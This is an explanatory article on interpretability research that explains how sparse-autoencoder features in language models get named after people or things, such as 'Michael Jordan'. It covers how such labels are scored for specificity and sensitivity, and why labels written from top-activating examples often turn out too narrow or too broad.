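# Naming a feature after a person or thing: how such labels are made, tested and found too narrow

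## What it means to name a direction after a person

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers look for recurring patterns in a language model's internal numbers and name each pattern after whatever seems to activate it, such as a programming error, a city or a famous person. This produces names like "the Michael Jordan feature" and "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". Each name is an interpretation, usually based on a small sample of text.

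### Activation vectors and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own long list of numbers, called an activation vector. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) gives the length of this list as 12,288 for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Some layers move information between tokens, so the vector at "Jordan" can come to encode that the previous token was "Michael".

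A list of 12,288 numbers is also a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The dot product measures how far an activation vector points along a direction, and is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the hypothesis that networks represent properties of their input as directions. Part of the evidence for this is an old result about word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

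Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), pointed out that his group's earlier definition of the hypothesis had mixed up the idea that each concept is a single direction with the idea that concepts add together and scale the way vectors do. He thought the second idea was the one that matters. A concept could satisfy it and still spread over several dimensions, in which case any one direction captures only part of the concept. So a model may not have exactly one direction for Michael Jordan, and a direction someone finds may not capture everything the model represents about him.

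Models also seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. If every concept needed a direction exactly perpendicular to all the others, GPT-3's vectors would have room for only 12,288 of them. Nearly perpendicular directions allow many more. Sanderson and Sun report a viewer's calculation that well over 40 billion would fit if angles as small as 85 degrees were acceptable. Researchers call this crowding superposition. It causes interference, because a strong signal along one direction registers faintly along many others. The interference stays low when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated all this in tiny networks trained on synthetic data, but said it was unclear what carries over to real ones. If it does carry over, a faint response along a "Jordan" direction may have nothing to do with Jordan.

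### The Michael-and-Jordan example

Sanderson and Sun's lesson illustrates how a network could pick out one person. Suppose direction M represents the first name Michael and a nearly perpendicular direction J represents the last name Jordan. Suppose also that a vector's dot product with M is 1 when the vector encodes "Michael" and zero or less when it does not, and likewise for J.

A unit with weights M + J can act as an AND gate for the two names. Its dot product with an activation vector x is (M + J)·x = M·x + J·x, which is 2 for Michael Jordan and at most 1 for Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan. Adding a bias of −1 gives 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 or less for the other two. A function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the unit is active only when both names are present. When it is active, the next step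 of the network adds a "basketball" direction to the vector, and it could add "Chicago Bulls" and "23" as well.

This is an assumption for teaching, and nobody measured these directions or this bias in a model. Sanderson and Sun themselves say that individual neurons very rarely represent a single clean feature like Michael Jordan.

Changing the bias in the example from −1 to −0.5 shows the central difficulty of naming. Michael Jordan now scores 1.5, and Michael Phelps and Alexis Jordan each score 0.5. The unit has become a weak detector of Michaels and Jordans in general, but Michael Jordan still scores highest, so a person who looked only at the highest-scoring texts could not tell the altered unit from the original.

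In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays. They found a group of Jordan-related features, rather than the single unit in the lesson. This group activated other features tied to known entities and known answers, which suppressed "can't answer" features that are active by default. The team grouped the features by hand and describes its short labels as "very rough interpretations" that miss considerable detail.

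### Where the features come from

Since neurons rarely match single concepts, researchers need some other way to find candidate directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions drawn from a large set. (Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of it.) Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the decomposition in this form:

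x ≈ c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, c is a constant vector that is the same for every token, each d is a learned direction, and each f(x) is a number that gives how active that feature is on this token. For nearly all features the number is zero. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the activity of a feature is

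f(x) = ReLU(w·x + b)

where w is a learned list of weights as long as x, w·x is their dot product, and b is a learned bias, a single number that sets the threshold. With b = −5, for instance, the feature stays at zero until w·x exceeds 5. The teaching example is a special case, with w = M + J and b = −1. Some SAEs swap ReLU for a function that also sets small positive values to zero, which removes part of the faint activity.

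Training optimizes the SAE to reconstruct x accurately while keeping total feature activity low. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Nothing in the training procedure refers to people or places, so the features are only numbered at first and are named afterwards.

Every feature has two vectors, and the phrase "the Jordan direction" doesn't distinguish between them. The weights w, with the bias b, determine when the feature fires. The direction d is what the feature contributes to the reconstructed vector, and so what later layers receive if someone turns the feature up. Işık's lecture slides, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, which also use the Michael Jordan example, draw a related distinction between information that lies along a direction, where changing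 the activation along it can alter behaviour, and information that a simple readout can recover. Texts that activate a feature are evidence about w and b, but only indirect evidence about the effect of d.

Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. An SAE's list of features is also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest SAE, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough when asked. A model can therefore represent a person who has no feature of their own, because several broader features can together identify that person.

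### Three claims in one name

Someone who calls a feature "the Michael Jordan feature" could mean that the text is about Jordan whenever the feature fires, that the feature fires whenever the text is about Jordan, or that changing the feature changes the model's output about Jordan. Each claim can be true without the others, so each needs its own experiment.

Templeton and colleagues tried to show that, for the features they highlighted, the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. They reported more trouble with the converse of the first claim, that the feature is active whenever the concept is present. This was partly because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and partly because a feature may represent something more specific than its visible examples suggest, and will then fail to respond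 to text chosen to fit the label.

The two claims about firing have standard measures. Anthropic defines specificity as the likelihood that the concept is present given that the feature fires, and sensitivity as the likelihood that the feature fires given that the concept is present. Both come out of a two-by-two table of counts. The numbers below are invented, for 100,000 passages of text:

| | Passage concerns Jordan | Passage does not concern Jordan |
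|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 10 |
| Feature silent | 210 | 99,690 |

In the top row, 90 of the 100 passages where the feature is active are about Jordan, so its specificity is 90%. In the left column, the feature is active on 90 of the 300 passages about Jordan, so its sensitivity is 30%. Someone who read only the active passages would be convinced that the label is right, because they would never see the 210 passages about Jordan where the feature is inactive.

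Interpretability researchers use "specificity" for what statisticians call precision. In medicine, specificity is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, which in this table would be 99,690 out of 99,700, or 99.99%. The two measures differ greatly whenever the concept is rare, as any one person is in a general sample of text. If the feature fired on 1,000 passages unrelated to Jordan instead of 10, specificity in the medical sense would still be about 99%, but precision would fall to 8%.

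The counts also depend on choices that a percentage doesn't show. "Active" may mean any value above zero or only values above some higher cut-off, and raising the cut-off can lower sensitivity but not raise it. The unit of text also matters. When Anthropic measured sensitivity, it counted a feature as having detected the concept if the feature was active anywhere in a 128-token snippet, which is more generous than requiring it to be active on a particular word. Someone must also decide whether a passage that mentions only "the Bulls' number 23" is about Michael Jordan.

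### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

An over-narrow label covers only part of what activates the feature. If a feature fires on Jordan, his teammates and 1990s basketball generally, then "Michael Jordan" is over-narrow, and the errors appear in the top right cell, where the feature is active and Jordan is absent. An over-broad label covers text on which the feature doesn't fire. If the feature fires only on Jordan's name in match reports, "Michael Jordan" is over-broad, and the errors appear in the bottom left cell. The label would be both too narrow and too broad for a feature that fires on all the players in match reports but never on Jordan in other text.

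A feature for a person can be hard to distinguish from a feature for a category. When Templeton and colleagues checked whether their SAEs had features for particular concepts, a human rater judged machine-written explanations of the most active features. "Mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a Feynman feature, but the same phrase with "especially Richard Feynman" just barely did. Shortening the second explanation to "Richard Feynman" would make the label too narrow, since the explanation also covers other physicists of that period.

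Researchers use precision and recall in two opposite ways. Sometimes they treat the feature as the detector and the concept as the truth, as in the table above. Sometimes they treat the label as a prediction and the feature's activity as the truth, so precision becomes recall and vice versa.

| Share measured | Feature as detector of the concept | Label as predictor of the feature |
|---|---|---|
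| Of active passages, those that fit the label | specificity (precision) | recall |
| Of passages that fit the label, those where the feature is active | sensitivity (recall) | precision |

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) treats a feature's label as a predictor of when the feature fires. It cites a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" still scored highly. That explanation has good recall because it catches every activation, but poor precision because it also predicts activity on every other "stop". In this report's terms, the feature has high specificity and low sensitivity for "stop", and the label is too broad.

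Researchers have found some labels too narrow and others too broad. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64 for its explanations as predictors. Recall was low because the labels were too narrow: a language model wrote them from the strongest examples, and the test included weaker ones. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which a subset of its descriptions were turned into search patterns. Roughly half matched their features almost perfectly, and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

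These results conflict less than they appear to, because a labeller who sees only top examples can miss the weaker, looser activations and can also miss a condition that all the top examples happen to share. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* gives a hypothetical case of the second error, in which a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the sample, the label "Tom" will get a perfect score. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a real case, in which an existing label described a feature as web-development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it at all. Texts written to fit a narrower label, which named the Dart programming language, activated it strongly. Neither set of results comes from features for people, so it remains an open question how often an entity's name is too narrow a label and how often it is too broad.

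### Passing one claim and failing another

Real features have shown problems like those in the invented table. In a 2024 follow-up to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic searched ordinary text for passages about the concepts behind the original paper's highlighted features and found that the features mostly did not respond. The "brain sciences" feature's strongest activations fitted its label very well, but it did not activate anywhere in a passage on nerve fibres and scar tissue in the central nervous system, which the rating model had scored 10 out of 10 for relevance. The feature that responded to the most brain-science passages seemed too broad, responding to descriptions of experiments on human subjects whether or not they involved the brain.

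Other features behave like the brain-sciences feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) examined 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test. A language model wrote new texts resembling each feature's activating examples. Only 82 features, about 6%, fired on half or fewer of their new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. But the study had already excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when the researchers shortened their example texts. Most named individuals are rare in text, so features for people may well have been among those excluded.

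Either the causal claim or the claims about firing can be true without the other. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models on whether the words that activate a feature match the words its direction d favours, and on whether turning the feature up makes the model produce those words. Few features scored high on both. One feature fired strongly on the word "primary", but when the researchers turned it up hard, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another scored zero on the activation side, so its top activating words gave no hint of its effect, and turning it up made the model write fluent sentences about hair. Someone who labelled this feature from the texts that activate it would have called it something else. The scores work on single tokens, so they would fit a common noun better than a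 two-word name.

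## How top examples and automated explanations produce the name

Most labels nonetheless come from the texts that activate a feature, because software can collect those texts before anyone has a guess about what the feature represents. A researcher runs a large body of text, or corpus, through the model and records how active each feature is on every token. The researcher then picks a few of the passages where a feature is active, and a person or a language model writes a label that fits them. The label is then scored on how well it predicts the feature's activity on test passages. Picking only the strongest passages can make the label too narrow, and the usual scoring method often fails to reveal this.

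### The explain, simulate and score method

Researchers originally inspected a network's units by hand, which isn't practical when there are hundreds of thousands of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead. They studied neurons, the individual units of the older model GPT-2, but later work on SAE features copied the design.

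For each neuron, researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and kept the five with the highest activation on any single token. GPT-4 received these five excerpts, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and wrote a short explanation. In the next step, called simulation, a model used only the explanation and some text to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

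OpenAI reported, in an announcement with the same title, that GPT-4 had explained all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", so even a high score applied only to strong activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident of these explanations were far from faithful.

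Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced cheaper tests. In detection, a scoring model is given a label and several passages, and predicts whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. They estimated that, with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model, detection would cost $588 per 100,000 features, compared with $18,700 for simulation one token at a time. The saving makes it affordable to test labels on passages that activate the feature weakly or not at all, as well as on those that activate it strongly.

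People also rated 81 labels, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection therefore did about as well as simulation, which takes more compute.

### What the explainer receives

The model that writes the label, usually called the explainer, works from very little text. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations on 10 million tokens and gave Llama 40 active passages per feature. Each passage was 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their activation levels listed after it. Writing a million labels this way would cost about $200. The team kept the passages short to save money and expected the method to do badly on features that depend on longer text. For a feature tied to a person, a passage might include "he" but not the name.

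Other studies use fewer examples. *Group-SAE* (2024) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ten passages that activated a feature and ten random ones. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) still described the ten highest-activating passages as the standard choice.

Ten or 20 passages may show only a tiny part of what a feature does. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand would fire 100,000 times in a corpus of 100 million tokens. The 20 strongest cases would be 0.02% of that total, and the other 99,980 would all be weaker. The reader may see slightly more than 0.02%, because a passage can contain several active tokens.

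Suppose that the 2,000 strongest of the 100,000 cases concern Michael Jordan and the rest concern other basketball players. Someone could read the top 2,000 examples without finding an exception to the label "Michael Jordan", although its specificity is only 2%.

Some features fire too rarely to fill a list of top examples. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never fired in their 10 million tokens, and that 30% fired no more than 200 times. Van der Ben and colleagues used a much smaller sample of 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. Of the 258 features that fired in one of their models, only 143 had ten active passages. For the rest, the "top ten" was every active passage in the sample, strong or weak. A feature for a little-known person could easily have too few active passages. A larger corpus would help with such a feature, whereas for the Jordan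 feature above the reader would need to look at weaker activations.

### Why a proper name wins

The texts that activate a feature most strongly are usually those that match everything it responds to. Take the formula from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(w·x + b), and suppose that w·x gains 3 when the text is about a basketball player, 2 when it is about the Chicago Bulls and 2 when it is about Jordan himself. Let b be −2. These numbers are invented:

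| Subject of the text | w·x | Activity after adding b |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 5 |
| Scottie Pippen, his Bulls teammate | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |
| Larry Bird of the Boston Celtics | 3 | 1 |
| The Bulls' finances | 2 | 0 |

This feature responds to basketball players in general, more strongly to Bulls players, and most strongly to Jordan. Because Jordan is famous, the corpus will mention him often enough that every top example will be about him. If it contained only three passages about him, Pippen would appear in fourth place and the explainer would have evidence for a broader label.

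When every example is about Jordan, "Michael Jordan", "Chicago Bulls players", "basketball players" and "athletes" all fit equally well. The examples can't determine which is right, so the choice depends on the explainer's tendencies and its instructions. Van der Ben and colleagues told their explainer to be "specific and concise" and to focus on the pattern common to all examples. Paulo and colleagues asked for short interpretations, forbade lists of alternatives and told the explainer that it need not mention uninformative examples. A proper name satisfies all these instructions better than "basketball players, especially those of the Bulls and most of all Michael Jordan" does. Such instructions probably push labels towards names, although neither team measured this.

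### The Kevin Durant feature

Two explainers can give the same feature different names. One example is feature 5228 in an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on activations near the start of GPT-2 small. On Neuronpedia, a public website that displays features with their labels and example texts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's label for the feature is "references to basketball players, specifically Kevin Durant", and GPT-4o mini's is "names of popular basketball players".

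If the feature fires only on Durant, the GPT-4o mini label is too broad. If it fires about equally on many players, the words "specifically Kevin Durant" are wrong. Both labels could also be partly right, if Durant produces the strongest activations and other players produce weaker ones. The GPT-3.5 label would then be more informative, but shortening it to "the Kevin Durant feature" would make it too narrow.

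The obvious check is to read the activating texts, but in 2026 the feature's page showed only the message "No Known Activations". The feature does fire, since the page gives its density, the share of tokens on which it is active, as 0.011%. The page's sample was 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, so the feature should have fired on about 346 of them. A person could settle the question in an afternoon by sorting all 346 by activation level and marking each as Durant, another player or neither.

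The page lists the tokens that the feature's direction d promotes most in the model's output, including "Durant" (1.04), "Westbrook" (0.84) and "Harden" (0.74). Durant, Russell Westbrook and James Harden were once teammates at the Oklahoma City Thunder, which suggests that the feature is about more than one man. But the list is noisy, with the word fragments "itect" (0.78) and "azard" (0.77) both ranking above "Harden". It also describes d, whereas the labels are claims about when the feature fires. The evidence on the page only weakly supports a label that includes other players, and it doesn't show whether Durant activates the feature more strongly than they do.

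### Ten top examples against ten random texts

Scoring can miss that a label is too narrow, because it often uses the same kind of examples that produced the label. Van der Ben and colleagues calculated detection scores from a feature's ten strongest passages and ten random passages on which it did not fire. Suppose a feature fires on all basketball players but most strongly on Jordan, and its ten strongest passages are all about him. A scorer given the label "Michael Jordan" gets all ten right. It also gets the ten random passages right, because none mentions Jordan, so the label scores 100%.

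A scorer given the label "basketball players" also gets the ten Jordan passages right. It would make a mistake on the random passages only if one of them was about a basketball player. If one passage in 500 is, a random sample of ten has about a 2% chance of including one. So "basketball players" will almost always score 100% too, and the test can't distinguish the two labels.

The test is harder if the active passages come from the feature's whole range of activations, including weak ones, or if the silent passages are on closely related subjects. The table below gives the results for two invented features, one that fires only on Jordan (correct label "Michael Jordan") and one that fires on all basketball players (correct label "basketball players"). In the rows that use the whole range, two of the all-players feature's ten active passages are about Jordan and eight are about other players.

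| Active passages / silent passages | Jordan-only feature: "Michael Jordan" | Jordan-only feature: "basketball players" | All-players feature: "Michael Jordan" | All-players feature: "basketball players" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest / ten random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten from whole range / ten random | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Ten strongest / ten on basketball | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
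| Ten from whole range / ten on basketball | 100% | 50% | 60% | 100% |

For the Jordan-only feature, the ten basketball passages that don't activate it are about other players, so the label "basketball players" wrongly predicts activity on all of them. For the all-players feature, the basketball passages that don't activate it are about arenas or rules and mention no player. A test needs both to sample the whole activation range and to include related passages that don't activate the feature, because the first exposes only labels that are too narrow and the second only labels that are too broad.

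### Examples from the whole range

Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing the examples used to write labels for more than 500 features. They tested each label on 100 passages where the feature was active, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 where it was inactive. Labels written from top examples had lower average scores than labels written from a random or evenly spread sample. They produced fewer false positives on inactive passages but more misses on active ones, and misses became more common as activation weakened.

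For one feature, Llama used the top examples to write a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. That label scored 74% on detection. When Llama used examples from the whole range, it wrote a label that also covered zones and cushions, as well as "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and this label scored 93%. The "buff" words, which share little with buffers except their spelling, were missing from the top examples.

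For another feature, the top examples produced the better label. Llama's label from those examples was about food, often leftovers, and scored 89%. Its label from the whole range was a vague one about words that come before or after prepositions and articles, and it scored 54%, when guessing would score about 50%. The weaker examples had obscured a pattern that was clear in the strong ones.

The open research group EleutherAI had reported the same general result in July 2024, on features from GPT-2 and a Llama model. Labels written from top examples were narrow, and labels written from the whole range of activations did better on weak ones. EleutherAI also pointed out that labels written from the whole range should have some advantage on a test that covers the same range. Their higher score therefore doesn't prove that weak activations are part of what the feature means. EleutherAI thought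 that weak activations tended to be less related to the feature's true concept, especially in small SAEs. If so, it may be right to leave them out of the label, and a label such as "Michael Jordan" might be accurate above some activation level. Measuring specificity separately at each level would test this.

How someone spreads the examples also matters. "A sample from every quartile" can mean two things, one of which is a sample from each of four groups with equal numbers of activations. In the example with 100,000 activations, each group would have 25,000, and the 2,000 Jordan cases would be 8% of the top group. A reader who took five cases from each group would have about a 66% chance of seeing no Jordan cases (0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66), and might not notice that Jordan activates the feature most strongly.

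The other meaning is to divide the range of activation levels into four equal bands. With the invented scores above, the top band runs from 3.75 to 5 and contains only Jordan. Pippen's score of 3 falls in the band below, and Bird's score of 1 in the lowest. A reader would see the strongest case and the weaker ones, but wouldn't learn that the lowest band contains far more cases unless someone also reported the counts. EleutherAI tested a mixed sample, with 20 passages from the strongest 200 and 20 from the whole range. A mixed sample like this seems the best choice for naming a feature after a person, because it shows both who is at the top and what else activates the feature.

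### Harder negatives

Random text makes a poor test because almost any label is enough to rule it out. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active on less than 0.1% of a corpus, so randomly chosen silent passages will be about all sorts of things. Suppose a feature fires on "Jordan" only when the text is about the basketball player. Random text is unlikely to mention the River Jordan or the country, so testing on it can't show whether the feature ignores them.

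EleutherAI suggested testing a label on passages that activate a similar feature. An SAE often has groups of features whose directions point almost the same way, which can be found by calculating the cosine of the angle between directions. A feature for Jordan might have neighbours for Pippen, Bird and basketball coaches. Passages that activate a neighbour but not the Jordan feature make good negatives, because a label that is too broad will wrongly predict activity on them. Similar features often fire on the same passage, so passages that also activate the Jordan feature have to be excluded. EleutherAI's early version didn't fully account for this overlap, so the results went in an appendix.

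In August 2024, Anthropic reported two tests of whether Claude could use a feature's top examples to predict when the feature would fire. In the sort evaluation, Claude saw the top examples for two features and picked the feature more likely to fire on a new passage. When the features were similar, this showed whether their examples were distinct enough to tell them apart. In the contrastive evaluation, a model wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained a chosen concept. When a feature fired on only one sentence of a pair, Claude used the feature's top examples to predict which one. Anthropic had often seen a feature fire on only one of two sentences that both fitted its apparent meaning, such as a "flower" feature that responded to a description of one kind of flower but not another.

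Anthropic used the sort and contrastive evaluations to compare types of SAE. Neither produces a label, but both would be useful to someone who wants to name a feature after a person. The sort evaluation could pair a Jordan feature with a Pippen feature, and the contrastive evaluation could use sentences that differ only in the player's name.

### Labels that are too broad

The first error people noticed was that explanations were too broad. The list of contributions in Bills and colleagues' paper credits Leo Gao with noticing this first and with finding a "don't stop" neuron. The "stop" label in the previous section is also too broad. An explainer is prone to this error because it receives only passages where the feature is active.

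To test 300 feature labels, EleutherAI had a language model write ten passages to fit each one. For a significant fraction of the labels, the passages failed to activate the feature. EleutherAI suggested that the labels may have left out necessary context, or that the model may not have been good enough at writing the passages.

*SAEExplainer* used the same idea to train an explainer that labels features without seeing example texts. The researchers insert a feature's direction d into a language model's activations and train the model to output a label, starting with existing labels from Neuronpedia. The model then writes several candidate labels for each new feature, and another model writes passages to fit each candidate. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those passages. Training makes high-scoring labels more likely and makes plausible labels with lower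 scores less likely. The researchers run this cycle twice.

They compared the results with labels that three other models had written through Neuronpedia. The scores below measure how well passages written from a label activate the feature, and are for the first of two layers tested in each model:

| Who wrote the label | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Neuronpedia's default | 21.0 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
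| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 54.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| *SAEExplainer* | 46.1 | 58.4 | 53.6 |

SAEExplainer's labels also scored highest on this measure in the second layer of each model. A stronger explainer usually helped too, although GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini on the largest model. The default labels, which visitors to Neuronpedia see first, scored low, which suggests that many of them are too broad or wrong.

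But this kind of training can make the opposite error worse. It rewards a candidate label only for its highest activation, so covering weaker cases earns nothing. For the invented feature that scores 5 on Jordan, 3 on Pippen and 1 on Bird, passages written for "Michael Jordan" would score 5, while passages written for "basketball players" would score less unless one of them mentioned Jordan. Training would favour "Michael Jordan", even though the feature fires on all three players. The Dart programming example from the previous section shows how hard the method pushes towards strong triggers. The passage written to fit the narrower label produced an activation of 135.5, while the highest on record for that feature was 80.6. A label that reliably produces very high activations shows what activates the feature most strongly, but not necessarily what it responds to in ordinary text.

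### Labels written from the direction alone

Labelling a feature without examples would avoid the problems that start with choosing them. Anthropic tried a simple version of this in August 2024 on an 18-layer model. Researchers gave the model a sentence beginning "The meaning of the word X is", inserted a feature's direction in place of X, and let the model finish the sentence. One feature they tried fired on "Jordan" in texts about Michael Jordan. With a weak insertion, the model answered "to go". With a much stronger insertion, it wrote that "he is the greatest of all time", which fits Jordan's reputation but doesn't identify him. A Jordan feature from a later layer did produce the name at high strength, but only in a confused statement that "Jordan" is a common word.

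Training improves on this. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 models to write a label from a feature's direction, and tested them on features not seen in training. A language model then judged whether each new label agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. With the largest model (27 billion parameters), an early layer and 48,000 training examples, 52% of labels agreed on a general test set of 1,000 features, and 56% agreed on another 1,000 that had passed a stricter quality filter. Agreement was much lower for small models and late layers, falling to about 4% in the worst case.

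A label can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, because Neuronpedia's labels are also inferred from activating examples. Before training, they kept only the labels that were specific, had a coherent pattern and matched the feature's top examples. "Michael Jordan" would easily pass that filter for a feature whose top examples are all about him, whatever the weaker ones contain. A model trained on such labels may well learn to prefer names too. The choice of examples can therefore still affect this method's output through the training data, even though the method reads no examples when it labels a new feature.

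### How far the procedure moves the score

Even a good test may give a different result when repeated. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. They tested roughly 250 features per experiment in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. In one experiment, they drew ten passages at random from the 100 that activated each feature most strongly, wrote a label and scored it, and repeated this five times. In others, they changed the explainer, reworded the label or used a different corpus.

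They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the procedure changes. An ICC near 1 means that a feature with a high score keeps it. An ICC near 0 means that the score says almost nothing about the feature. By convention, anything below 0.5 is poor. For detection, the most stable of the four scores they tested, the results were:

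| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Which ten strong passages were drawn | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The explainer, Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Drawing another ten passages from the same top 100 changed a feature's score much more than changing the explainer or rewording the label did. For simulation, the intraclass correlation across draws was slightly below zero on both models. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores hardly changed, and labels for the same feature stayed similar even when their scores differed a lot, so a researcher who checked only the averages or the wording would have missed the problem.

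Some of this instability may come from the small size of the test. With ten active and ten silent passages, one wrong answer changes the accuracy by five percentage points. If most features have similar scores, a few such changes can reorder them. The study also used only one scoring model and one layer per model, so the exact figures may not hold for other scoring models or layers. It did not use the larger tests of Paulo and colleagues, which have 200 passages per feature and should give steadier results.

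The study also casts doubt on fuzzing, which had matched human ratings best in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. Its ICC was only about 0.25 when labels were reworded without changing their meaning. A scoring method can match human ratings fairly well across many labels and still be unreliable for any one of them. Someone deciding whether to call a feature "Michael Jordan" needs a reliable score for that particular label.

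Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with several draws and reporting how much the scores change, along with the corpus, the explainer, and the number of examples and how they were chosen. For an entity label, the source of the draws matters most. They took all five of their draws from the top 100 passages. For the feature with 2,000 strong Jordan activations, every such draw would have contained only Jordan, so the label "Michael Jordan" could have scored 100% on all five even if it was wrong.

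## Testing specificity: is the entity present when the feature is active?

Researchers usually check a label beyond the passages that activate a feature most strongly by sorting the feature's activations by strength, judging a sample at each level, and seeing how weak the activations can get before the label stops fitting.

### How the test works

The researcher runs a large corpus through the model and records every token on which the feature is active and its activation level. The researcher then divides the range from zero to the highest recorded level into bins of equal width and draws the same number of tokens at random from each bin. A judge, either a person or a language model, reads each token in its surrounding text and decides whether the label fits. The researcher shouldn't tell the judge which bin a text came from, since that would hint at the expected answer. Finally, the researcher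 plots the share of texts that fit the label against activation level.

Here are invented figures for a feature with the label "Michael Jordan" that fired 10,000 times in a corpus:

| Activation level | Average level in the bin | Times active | Share of judged texts about Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.5 | 9,000 | 5% |
| 3 to 6 | 4 | 800 | 40% |
| 6 to 9 | 7 | 200 | 98% |

The researcher draws equal numbers of activations from each bin because a plain random sample of 100 would contain only about two from the top bin. But a simple average of the three percentages overstates the feature's specificity. The average is 48%, while the overall specificity is about 10%, because 90% of the feature's activations are in the bottom bin.

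The number of texts per bin limits the graph's precision. With 50 texts, a true share of 80% will usually come out between 69% and 91%. Even if all 50 texts fit the label, as many as 6% of the activations in that bin could be exceptions.

Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had relied too much on top examples. When they compared SAE features with neurons in a small language model, they therefore grouped examples into bins at 11 evenly spaced activation levels. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 bins across 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, partly on how well the examples fitted his overall interpretation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Bins with stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than bins with weaker ones.

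### Using a formula as the judge

For a few features, Bricken and colleagues could replace the human judge with a calculation. One of these features fired on Arabic script, which a computer can recognise from the characters. For each token s, they estimated

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

where P(s | Arabic script) is how often the token occurs in Arabic-script text and P(s) is how often it occurs in all the data. A token that is equally common in both scores log 1, which is 0. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the data, so a token that occurs nowhere else is 1/0.0013, or about 770, times as common in Arabic-script text as in the data overall. Its score is about 6.6 if the logarithm is natural.

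Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5.

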